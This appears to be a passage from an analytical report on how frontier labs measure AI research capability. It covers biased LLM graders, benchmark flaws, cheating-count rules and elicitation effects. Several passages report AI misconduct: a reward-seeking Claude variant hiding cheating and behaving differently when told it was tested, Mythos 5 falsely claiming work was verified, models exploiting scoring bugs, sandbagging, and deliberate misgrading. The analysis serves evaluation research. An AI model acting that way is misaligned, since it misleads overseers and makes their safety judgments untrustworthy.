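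Graders also tend to favour familiar text, such as text in their own style, to which they assign high probabilities. A weak, borderline research report is more likely to pass if it has the structure and phrasing the grader would have produced. Familiarity can help successful attempts too, so both *s* and *f* rise. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tests graders for a dental-hygiene chatbot, notes that models recognise and favour their own output, and that later research linked the preference to familiarity as well as to model family. A grader from another company may therefore have the same preference if both companies trained their models on similar text.

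A model trained on a grader's rewards produces more of the failures that the grader passes, so the false-pass rate can rise even if the grader doesn't change. Suppose the grader passes failed attempts that report an experiment the model never ran, and rejects all other failures. If training raises the share of failures that report such an experiment from 10% to 40%, *f* rises from 0.10 to 0.40. With *p* still at 0.80 and *s* at 0.95, the score rises from 78% to 84%.

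To study an extreme version of this behaviour, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward, according to thezvi. When the context mentioned a reward or a grader, the model often did whatever would maximise its score, even in ways that its training tasks had not covered. When researchers told the model that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating. But on one set of coding tasks, it cheated significantly less when they told it the tasks were a test for cheating. Anthropic built this model for an experiment, so it does not show how often ordinary models behave this way, but Anthropic also found elevated rates of "grader-oriented reasoning" in Mythos 5, which it released.

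A developer can also cause an error by replacing a grader between model generations. The replacement may be justified, since an old grader may not be able to follow a stronger model's work and may fail correct attempts. But the new grader will have its own values of *s* and *f*, so the developer has to retest the old model with it before comparing the scores.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, includes a chart of success rates on coding tasks across several generations of Claude. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic says that "a Claude judge" decided whether each session succeeded, but its note on the chart doesn't name a version. If Anthropic used the same judge throughout, a change of judge can't explain the rise. If it changed judges, part of the rise could be measurement drift, a change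 in results caused by the method rather than the model. It would be hard to explain a 50-point rise by a change of judge alone, but a few points of drift could decide whether a model near a threshold is judged to have crossed it.

A capable model used as a grader could also misgrade deliberately, in either direction.

### Whether a dependent grader adds any evidence

A critic could argue that a dependent grader only repeats the tested model's own opinion of its work. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

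1. A pass is evidence of success only if the grader passes successes more often than failures.
2. The failures that the grader has to catch are mostly attempts that the model itself judged to be correct.
3. A dependent grader overlooks the same mistakes as the model.
4. The grader therefore passes those failures about as often as it passes successes, so a pass adds nothing to the fact that the model submitted the work.

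By the rules of probability, a pass on a single attempt multiplies the odds that the attempt succeeded by *s*/*f*, where *s* is the probability that the grader passes a success and *f* is the probability that it passes a failure. With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.10, a pass multiplies the odds by 9.5, but with *s* = 0.98 and *f* = 0.40, it multiplies them by only 2.45. If *s* and *f* are equal, the odds do not change, so a pass is evidence of success only if the grader passes successes more often than failures.

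A developer may object that it only needs to know which of two models is better, not which attempts succeeded. If the grader has the same *s* and *f* for both models, the gap between their scores is (*s* − *f*) times the true gap. Over 1,000 tasks, even a poor grader can then usually put the models in the right order. *Judging the Judges* (2024), which compared automated graders with human ones, also found that cheaper methods may be suitable for ranking models when their exact scores don't matter. Anthropic relied on a ranking in June 2026, when it found in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model did not cross the AI research threshold, "being less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation" (Anthropic, 2026).

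But a ranking cannot show that the better model is below the threshold. The verdict on Sonnet 5 depends on the earlier verdict on Mythos 5, so an error in the earlier one could carry over. A ranking is also less reliable if the grader is more lenient towards one model, as it would be if the grader shared more blind spots with that model.

The claim that models mostly submit work they judged to be correct is doubtful. In one of Anthropic's published examples, Mythos 5 told a user that it had "verified end-to-end" a reporting workflow that it had never run, and the workflow failed as soon as the user tried it. The model could have avoided this mistake without any new knowledge by running the workflow, and another copy of the model could have seen from the log that it hadn't. Among the 886 uses, Anthropic put this case in a group of 16 in which the model reported work as done or verified when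 it wasn't. In a group of 41, the model stated unverified guesses as facts. Claude found these mistakes, so a dependent grader can catch some failures, but the counts don't show how many it missed.

Even when the model believes its work is correct, the grader may have information the model lacked, such as an expert's rubric or the right answer. For an experiment described in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic staff picked 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. They showed various models only the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the rest of the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the later Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

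The rest of the session is useful evidence about the researcher's choice, but nobody followed the model's suggestion, so the grader had to estimate where it would have led. A blind spot that the grader shares with the model could affect that estimate, and the familiar style of another Claude model's answer could affect the comparison. The grader's extra information therefore only partly addresses the critic's objection.

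A pass adds nothing only if *s* and *f* are equal, and even the lenient grader's pass multiplies the odds of success by 2.45. The more defensible conclusion is that a dependent grader provides some evidence, but less than its record on other models' work suggests. To find out how much less, the developer needs trusted human grades for a sample of the tested model's own attempts. It could also use those grades to correct the score statistically.

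Running the same grader again does not solve the problem. If two graders make independent errors and each passes 10% of failures, both will pass a given failure 1% of the time. Two copies of one grader that share the same blind spots will both pass it close to 10% of the time. Their agreement shows that the grading is consistent, but not that it is correct. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites earlier research which found that a panel of small models from different families can match human grades better than one large model.

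### Why AI research thresholds are a special case

For most dangerous capabilities, the skill being tested is different from the skill of building tests. Two of the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5 do not depend on a language model's opinion. In one test, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the model's attempts to design RNA sequences. Dyno used the same rubric it had applied to human candidates, and one of its scores measured how closely the model's predictions matched known values. In the other, a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitBench, fixed programs check each stage of an attack on the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. They repeat parts of the check under several randomised memory layouts, so a model gets no credit for copying a leaked memory address.

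AI research engineers write test harnesses, build graders and analyse results, so a model that becomes better at their work also becomes more useful for building the test that measures it. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. According to Axios, Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2, "heavily" for coding and agentic work.

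This could produce an error without any intent to deceive. Suppose the invented developer asks its newest model to tidy up the program that decides whether a training run succeeded. The model introduces a bug that makes the program accept runs that stopped early, and a second copy of the model misses it in review. The developer then tests a third copy. Some of its training runs stop early, and the program passes them. The same blind spot has affected how the grader was built, how it was reviewed and the attempts it grades.

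The model's abilities can also affect which tasks are in the test. Thezvi describes CoBench, an Anthropic test that asks a model to diagnose the causes of problems the company has already solved. Anthropic left out the tasks that Mythos Preview could already do reliably. It considers 85% to be about the level of a model that could fully substitute for its research staff, and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Suppose a model reliably solves 40 of 100 problems and half of the other 60. It scores 70% on the full set, but only 50% once those 40 are removed. Removing saturated problems is reasonable, but it makes 85% a much harder target.

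*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that automation may also make research harder for people to understand and its errors harder to notice. Researchers who no longer do the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to check it. But AI systems leave extensive logs, can help people check other systems, and could free researchers to spend more time on oversight. Chan and colleagues do not claim to know which effects will be stronger, and propose that companies measure them, for instance by counting the errors that human review missed in past work.

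Some tests of AI research ability need little judgment to grade, such as making a program run faster, but most of them are now too easy for current models. On one of Anthropic's tasks, the company estimates that a person would need 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup, and Opus 5 reached about 449-fold. It passed the human thresholds on all but two tasks in the suite. The remaining evidence, such as whether a long session was successful or a research decision was sensible, depends more on judgment. There is so much of this evidence that it is tempting to have a language model grade it.

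In the verdicts on Mythos 5 and Opus 5, the most important evidence on whether the model could replace researchers was Anthropic's own experience of using it. Staff can share biases with each other and with their employer, but their judgment does not come from the model's training. That judgment may still become less independent as they rely more on Claude to summarise results and review code.

A developer has a problem if it relies on its own model to judge research while saying that the model lacks research judgment. If the model's judgment is poor, its grades for open-ended research deserve little trust, and if its judgment is good, the model has part of the ability described by the threshold. The developer can reply that applying an expert's rubric is easier than choosing what to study. Anthropic draws a similar distinction when it says that Claude speeds up engineering more than research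 judgment. This is a good defence of using Claude to check whether a program ran, but a weaker one of using it to decide whether an experiment was worth running.

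## What is known about how AI graders err

Researchers have measured several of these errors, mostly on short texts and exam questions, because they can check thousands of those with little effort. There is much less evidence from long research tasks, which matter most for judging whether a model has crossed an AI research threshold. None of the experiments described here tested a grader that the graded model had itself trained, so any estimate of the error in that case has to be inferred from graders with weaker ties to the model they grade.

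### Preference for familiar work

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then showed each model its own summaries beside summaries by other models and people, and asked which was better or which the model had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

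They also trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 examples, accuracy rose above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. This is fairly close to training a grader on the tested model's attempts, although the labels only showed who wrote each summary, not whether it was good.

A model that prefers its own summary may be biased, or it may have written the better one. To separate these explanations, Chen, Wei and colleagues (*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, 2025) tested models from seven families on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but mostly because those answers were right. When a model's own answer was wrong, the model often still preferred it, and this was more pronounced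 in stronger models. Making models reason at length before judging reduced this bias.

This is a problem for threshold tests because a grader has to catch wrong answers. A developer that replaces its grader with a stronger model from the same series will probably get more accurate grades overall, but the remaining errors may be more biased towards the tested model.

In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues compared the scores of nine AI graders with those of human experts on more than 5,000 responses. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own responses higher scores than the experts' ratings could explain, and they also favoured other models from their own families.

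In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained small models on text that a larger model had written, then used the larger model as the grader. It favoured the models trained on its own text. None of these studies tested the reverse case, in which the tested model helps to train the grader.

Style explains only part of this. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), looked at whether a grader favours models that get the same questions right and wrong as it does. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two good models agree most of the time whatever their relationship. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. Goel and colleagues therefore measured agreement beyond that level. In a simplified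 form that counts only right and wrong answers, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models in this example actually match on 88% of questions, their similarity is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each possible answer.

In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, one of the graders, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 2 series, marked about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models, including five other Gemma models. With that many answers, chance moves a model's score by only about half a percentage point. Among models of equal accuracy, graders gave higher scores to those more similar to themselves, so the bias can occur even when the grader and the tested model come from different companies. The researchers also found that more capable models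 made more similar mistakes.

### Shared mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured shared mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. Their main measure was how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, made up of four-option questions, the rate was 60%. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

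These figures allow a rough estimate of a grader's false-pass rate. Suppose a grader works out its own answer to each question and passes any attempt that matches. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the tested model gets wrong, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, it passes 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the tested model's wrong answers. If wrong answers matched only by chance, it would pass about 17%.

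Similar training explains only part of the 60%. Exam writers include tempting wrong answers, and two unrelated models, or two students, may choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to correct and may attract better models. But tempting options alone would not explain why the overlap was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or architecture.

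Errors also overlapped more between accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A developer that uses a competitor's model as its grader removes one source of shared error, but probably gains less independence than it would have a few years ago. Both studies used exam-style questions, so the figures may not carry over to a two-day engineering task, where there are many more ways to be wrong.

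### Agreement with experts on long tasks

For long tasks, the usual check is to compare a grader's marks with an expert's. The best grader in *PaperBench* did fairly well on this, as described earlier. OpenAI made a similar comparison in *GDPval* (2025), a test built from professional work in 44 occupations, with tasks that take an expert about seven hours on average. Experts and an automated grader each chose the better of two pieces of work. The grader agreed with a human expert 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between two experts.

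The grader therefore agreed with the experts nearly as much as they agreed with each other, but that agreement wasn't very high, so a developer cannot treat one expert's mark as the truth. An agreement rate, like the F1 score in *PaperBench*, also doesn't show whether the grader is too lenient or too strict.

Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. It found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of them before release and missed the rest.

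Those bugs had already got past Anthropic's engineers, so they were harder to spot than most, and Claude's miss rate on ordinary faulty code is probably lower. But Anthropic presents the result as Claude catching its human engineers' mistakes. If humans did write the faulty code, the result is weak evidence of how many bugs Claude would miss in code written by Claude, where its miss rate might be higher. Anthropic also doesn't give the reviewer's false alarm rate, which matters because a reviewer that rejected every change would have caught all of the bugs.

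### Graders without a model

A developer might try to avoid these problems by grading with ordinary software, as the widely used coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified does. It contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and predefined tests check whether it works.

Before this benchmark came out in 2024, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 problems from an older collection, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these 500, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 (about 82) had tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests required the fix to be written in one particular way, and others checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.

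The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because something seemed to be wrong with them. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, though there could be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. If the tests for those 82 accepted only the original fix, a model that solved all 500 problems in its own way would score 83.6%, which is below the invented developer's cut-off of 85%.

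OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. When flawed tests reject every correct solution except the original fix, a model that remembers that fix could score much higher than an equally capable model that works out its own solution.

The same tests also pass code that a project's maintainers would reject. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written fixes. METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after accounting for the fact that they sometimes reject good human work.

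This comparison is a bit harsh on the models. Human contributors usually get comments and a second try, which these models did not, and some of the objections were about code quality rather than whether the fix worked. But a threshold such as "can do the day-to-day work of a research engineer" presumably includes writing code that colleagues will accept. For that threshold, the tests are too strict about a few narrow aspects of a fix's behavior and too lenient about nearly everything else, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

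### How to count cheating

Even when everyone agrees on what happened in each attempt, the score depends on what counts as a success. METR's main measure of AI models is the time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours. All three were based on the same attempts, but they differed in how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated.

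Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 30 and cheats in 30, for instance by exploiting a bug in the scoring program. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%. If the cheating attempts are excluded, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so the first rule puts the horizon below this length and the other two put it above.

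METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of many lengths. If the curve falls slowly among the longest tasks, a small change in the success rate there can move the 50% point a long way. METR also considers its current tasks unreliable above 16 hours, and the two higher figures are well beyond that, so 270 hours is not a serious estimate of what the model can do. Still, the highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or roughly four and a half doublings. Anthropic describes time horizons as recently doubling about every four months, so the spread is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress.

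The right rule depends on the threshold. If the threshold is about doing research, it is fair to count an attempt that tricks the scoring program as a failure, because the model hasn't done the research. The model might still have managed the task honestly if it had tried. For a cybersecurity threshold, breaking into the scoring program could itself be evidence of the dangerous skill. A developer that chooses the rule after seeing all three numbers is in effect choosing whether the model crosses the threshold.

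### A good score and a rejected paper

Two experiments from 2026 came to very different conclusions about whether AI agents can do research on their own. In April, Anthropic published one in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

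Kirgis and colleagues reported the other in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

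Two rejections are a small sample, since two randomly chosen cases would both fail 9% of the time even if agents produced acceptable research 70% of the time. The original authors may also have been hard to please because they had spent months on their own approach to each question. But they knew the subject better than almost anyone else and could notice when a competent-looking experiment didn't answer the question.

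The two results are compatible because the experiments left different parts of the work to the agents. In Anthropic's experiment, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so the agents always knew what counted as progress and could try again whenever their score was low. The score of 97% may well have been correct, but Anthropic adds that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An expert reviewer would ask about that sort of weakness, which the score would not show.

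An accurate automated score can still lead to an inflated verdict if the developer treats success on scoreable problems as success at research in general. This concern also applies to outside assessments. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the benchmark index behind one of its estimates covers tasks that are easy to verify and could exaggerate the real improvement.

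### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a measure of how much of its research Claude does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work.

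Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Anthropic had its own models rate the company's AI research and development using internal work records, including Slack messages. The models rated 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. They rated more than 90% at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

At least 64% of the work was rated AL3, so even a small tendency to round up to AL4 would visibly change the results. If the rater wrongly moved one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4, the true share of AL3 work would be about 71%, and that of AL4 work about 19% instead of 26%. The difference between "close direction" and "supervision" is also a matter of judgment, and the person who gave the direction may not have written much of it down.

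However, a steady error of this kind can't explain the rise. If the rater had already been rating a tenth of AL3 tasks as AL4 in February, that month's figure would have exceeded 1% once a tenth of the work was truly at AL3. The simplest explanation is that Claude took on more work, which fits the release of much stronger models over those months. But part of the rise could be measurement drift, if Anthropic used a newer rater for August or if staff had started to leave more of their record-keeping to Claude.

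The most likely error is overstating Claude's share of the work. When Claude does a task, it leaves logs and summaries, while a researcher who spent an afternoon deciding what the task should be may leave one line in Slack. Claude also overstates what it did in some summaries, as when Mythos 5 reported unfinished work as done. A grader that accepts such summaries without checking them will give Claude too much credit. A grader could also understate Claude's share, since people don't always mention that Claude did the work they are reporting. The experiments on self-preference don't settle this, because they tested whether a model overrates the quality of its work, not whether it exaggerates its share.

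According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring how much of the work Claude leads, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. Neither Business Today nor Mint mentions a comparison with human ratings. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, and to have them monitor measures like this one. The evaluators could ask the people who did a sample of the tasks how much direction Claude had needed.

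Even a perfectly accurate index would not show whether Anthropic had reached its research threshold, and the company's policy, which is older than the index, sets no cut-off for index scores. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the total time would fall to 74%, making research about 1.35 times as fast, well short of double. Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude wrote more of the company's code and human review became the new bottleneck. In practice, Claude also speeds up much of the work it doesn't lead, so the real acceleration could be higher than 1.35 times, but the index can't show by how much.

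### Choosing the next research step

In the comparison of research steps introduced earlier, *When AI builds itself* also uses Claude to judge Claude. The comparison tests research judgment, which Anthropic says is the ability its models most clearly lack. A Claude judge with hindsight assessed 129 moments from sessions between January and March 2026. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time.

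Anthropic warns that these figures don't compare models with researchers on equal terms, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better. It uses the researcher's choice only as a baseline for comparing models with each other. Its account describes no human check of the judge's individual decisions.

Anthropic checked the judge for bias by running the same test on another 127 moments, in which the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of these cases. A judge that always favoured text by another Claude would have preferred them far more often, so the check rules out the crudest kind of bias.

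But the judge still has access to the outcome of each session. In the first set, the researcher's choice led to a detour, and in the second it worked. A judge that based its ratings only on these outcomes and ignored the model's suggestions would favour the models in the first set and the researcher in the second, producing much the same contrast as Anthropic found. Such a judge would not have rated Mythos Preview above Opus 4.5, though, so the real judge must have responded to something in the suggestions, whether their quality or their style.

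The pass-rate formula shows how much bias could matter. If none of the suggestions in the second set was really better than the researcher's move, the judge's false-pass rate there was 20%. If the judge also had the same false-pass rate in the first set and recognised every suggestion that was better, the true rates would be about 39% for Opus 4.5 and 55% for Mythos Preview. Both are lower than the published figures, but the gap between the models is slightly wider, at 16 points instead of 13. A constant bias therefore affects the comparison with researchers much more than it affects the trend.

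Bias could explain the whole trend only if the judge were more lenient towards the newer model. Under the same assumptions, its false-pass rate would have to be 20% for Opus 4.5 and about 41% for Mythos Preview. That difference is large, but possible if the judge is a recent Claude model whose style and blind spots are closer to Mythos Preview's. Anthropic doesn't name the version it used.

Chance could also account for some of the rise. With 129 moments and one verdict on each, the difference between 51% and 64% is about twice its standard error if we treat the two sets of results as independent. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because both models were tested on the same moments.

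Most of these errors would make Claude's research judgment look better than it is, and so trigger a threshold too early. The judge could also err the other way, for instance by rejecting a good idea because nothing in the rest of the session confirmed it. To estimate how often even good answers lose, Anthropic had a model that could see the whole session write an "ideal" next step, and used that step's win rate as a practical ceiling. This helps interpret the 64%, but a model also wrote the ideal answer, and the same kind of judge would have graded it.

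The 20% in the bias check is a single figure for all the models. Separate figures for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview would show whether the judge was more lenient towards the newer one.

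## Better elicitation and the moving score

Even a perfect grader can only score the work a model produces, and the quality of that work depends partly on elicitation, the choices testers make to get the best performance out of the model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have.

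### Three senses of performance

A model's default performance is what it does with simple instructions, few tools and one attempt. Its best current performance is what it does with the strongest methods known today. Its future performance is what the same weights will do with methods nobody has developed yet. The invented developer gave its model a harness but only one attempt at each task, so its 83% probably lies between the model's default and its best current performance.

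Thresholds describe what a model can do, which could mean more than one thing. Default performance is the easiest to measure and repeat. If every model gets the same plain setup, a higher score suggests a better model rather than a more skilled evaluator. But somebody who wants help with an attack will rephrase, retry and add tools, so a threshold based on default performance doesn't account for the people it should guard against.

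Best current performance describes what a determined person could do with the model today. In guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) gives three reasons not to test only the model as it stands. A thief or an insider could modify it. Users of a widely available model will try many approaches, and it is hard to put a limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve. A developer could also have adjusted the model so that it fails the specific tasks in the test but keeps most of the ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to do. However, the score then depends on the evaluators' skill and patience, and today's best methods may be out of date in a few months.

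The case for judging a model by its future performance is that safeguards have to hold for as long as people can use the model. Someone who steals the weights can apply any elicitation method developed later. But nobody can measure future performance, and a developer that tried to allow for every conceivable method would have to treat almost any model as dangerous.

As a compromise, METR targets the capabilities that people could probably reach with a plausible amount of further work on the model. A developer can make this target more definite by asking what people could get from the model before its next assessment. The developer then measures the model's best current performance and adds a forecast of further gains. If the weights are public or stolen, the developer can't restrict access to them after a later assessment, so the forecast has to cover a much longer period.

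### The levers of elicitation

Of the ways to improve elicitation, changing the prompt takes the fewest resources. In March 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open mathematics problem from Epoch AI's collection. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that three other models, from three companies, could then solve it at least some of the time in Epoch's own harness. Several models apparently had the ability, but someone had to elicit it. The episode doesn't show how much the prompt contributed, because the harness and the number of attempts may also have mattered.

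Repeated attempts help with any task that a model solves only sometimes. If it succeeds with probability *q* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With *q* at one third, this is 70% for three attempts and 98% for ten. In the invented test, suppose the model always solves 780 tasks, solves another 100 half of the time, and never solves the remaining 120. With one attempt at each task, the expected number of passes is 780 + 50 = 830. With two attempts, it is 780 + 75 = 855, which is over the cut-off of 850. The extra attempts are only useful to someone who can tell which of them succeeded. A user can easily check whether a program runs, but it is harder to tell which of ten plausible plans for an experiment would work.

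A poor harness can hide a model's abilities. When METR (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in different harnesses, two open-source ones did noticeably worse than METR's own very simple one. The ARC-AGI-3 results below are more recent and show a much larger gap.

Evaluators usually cap the computing budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the newest models' time horizon on the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. (AISI used an 80% success rate for these horizons, stricter than METR's usual 50%.) On software engineering tasks, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first.

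On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work. Newer models also make better use of extra computing. Over the past year, the trend in cybersecurity time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so an evaluator who keeps an old token cap will underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

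There may be no natural point at which to stop increasing a model's token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, one more doubling would take the model to about 35%. While the success rate is still rising with the budget, any single score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

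The clearest figures for fine-tuning come from a 2024 METR experiment. The raw version of GPT-4 completed 5% of 195 tasks, and the version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions completed 30%, a gain about as large as that from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step, which raised the score to 38%, though this increase could be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for this sort of work. AISI's results make that conclusion look dated, at least for computing budgets. METR's agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, while recent models still improve at a hundred times that number.

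Refusals can lower a model's score even when it could have answered correctly. Suppose a model refuses 200 of 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and answers 680 of the other 800 correctly. If refusals count as failures, it scores 68%, but it got 85% of the questions it attempted. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the industry body's large member developers, recommends keeping test versions of a model that rarely refuse, because even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with known tricks or basic fine-tuning.

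METR's guidelines classify a refusal as a "spurious" failure, along with software bugs and giving up with most of the budget unused. Evaluators should repair these failures or count the attempts as successes. A "real" failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, has no obvious remedy. Evaluators should leave it in the score if a good-faith effort doesn't fix it. They should make that effort on a separate set of practice tasks, because tuning the harness to the test itself may produce a score that overstates what the model can do elsewhere. METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses that it has not fully tested.

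However hard the evaluators try, a low score alone cannot rule a capability out, because a model may deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging.

### ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

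The two scores came from different harnesses. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, has a Standard harness that gives every company's model the same minimal interface. A model can keep notes it writes, but it loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses "compaction" to condense a conversation that grows too long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

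| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gain in points | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
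| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The headline figures come from different effort settings, so the top row gives the cleanest comparison. There, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 35.9 points. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at the lowest effort setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting, and they used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses.

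If a developer had written a cut-off of 85% on ARC-AGI-3 into its framework, one of Astra's scores would have been above it and another, from the same day, below it. Both scores are valid. ARC Prize says the Standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The higher score is the relevant one for a threshold about danger, because OpenAI sells those features with its models, while the lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with older models.

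People almost immediately began comparing scores from different harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and The Next Web had printed it too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%. The improvement on the same harness was therefore 54.9 points, which is still enormous, but the published comparison added another 37 points from the change of harness.

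### FrontierMath Erdős: two problems or five

Choices other than the harness also matter. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026, each posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. False passes should therefore be very rare, and almost all the uncertainty comes from the elicitation.

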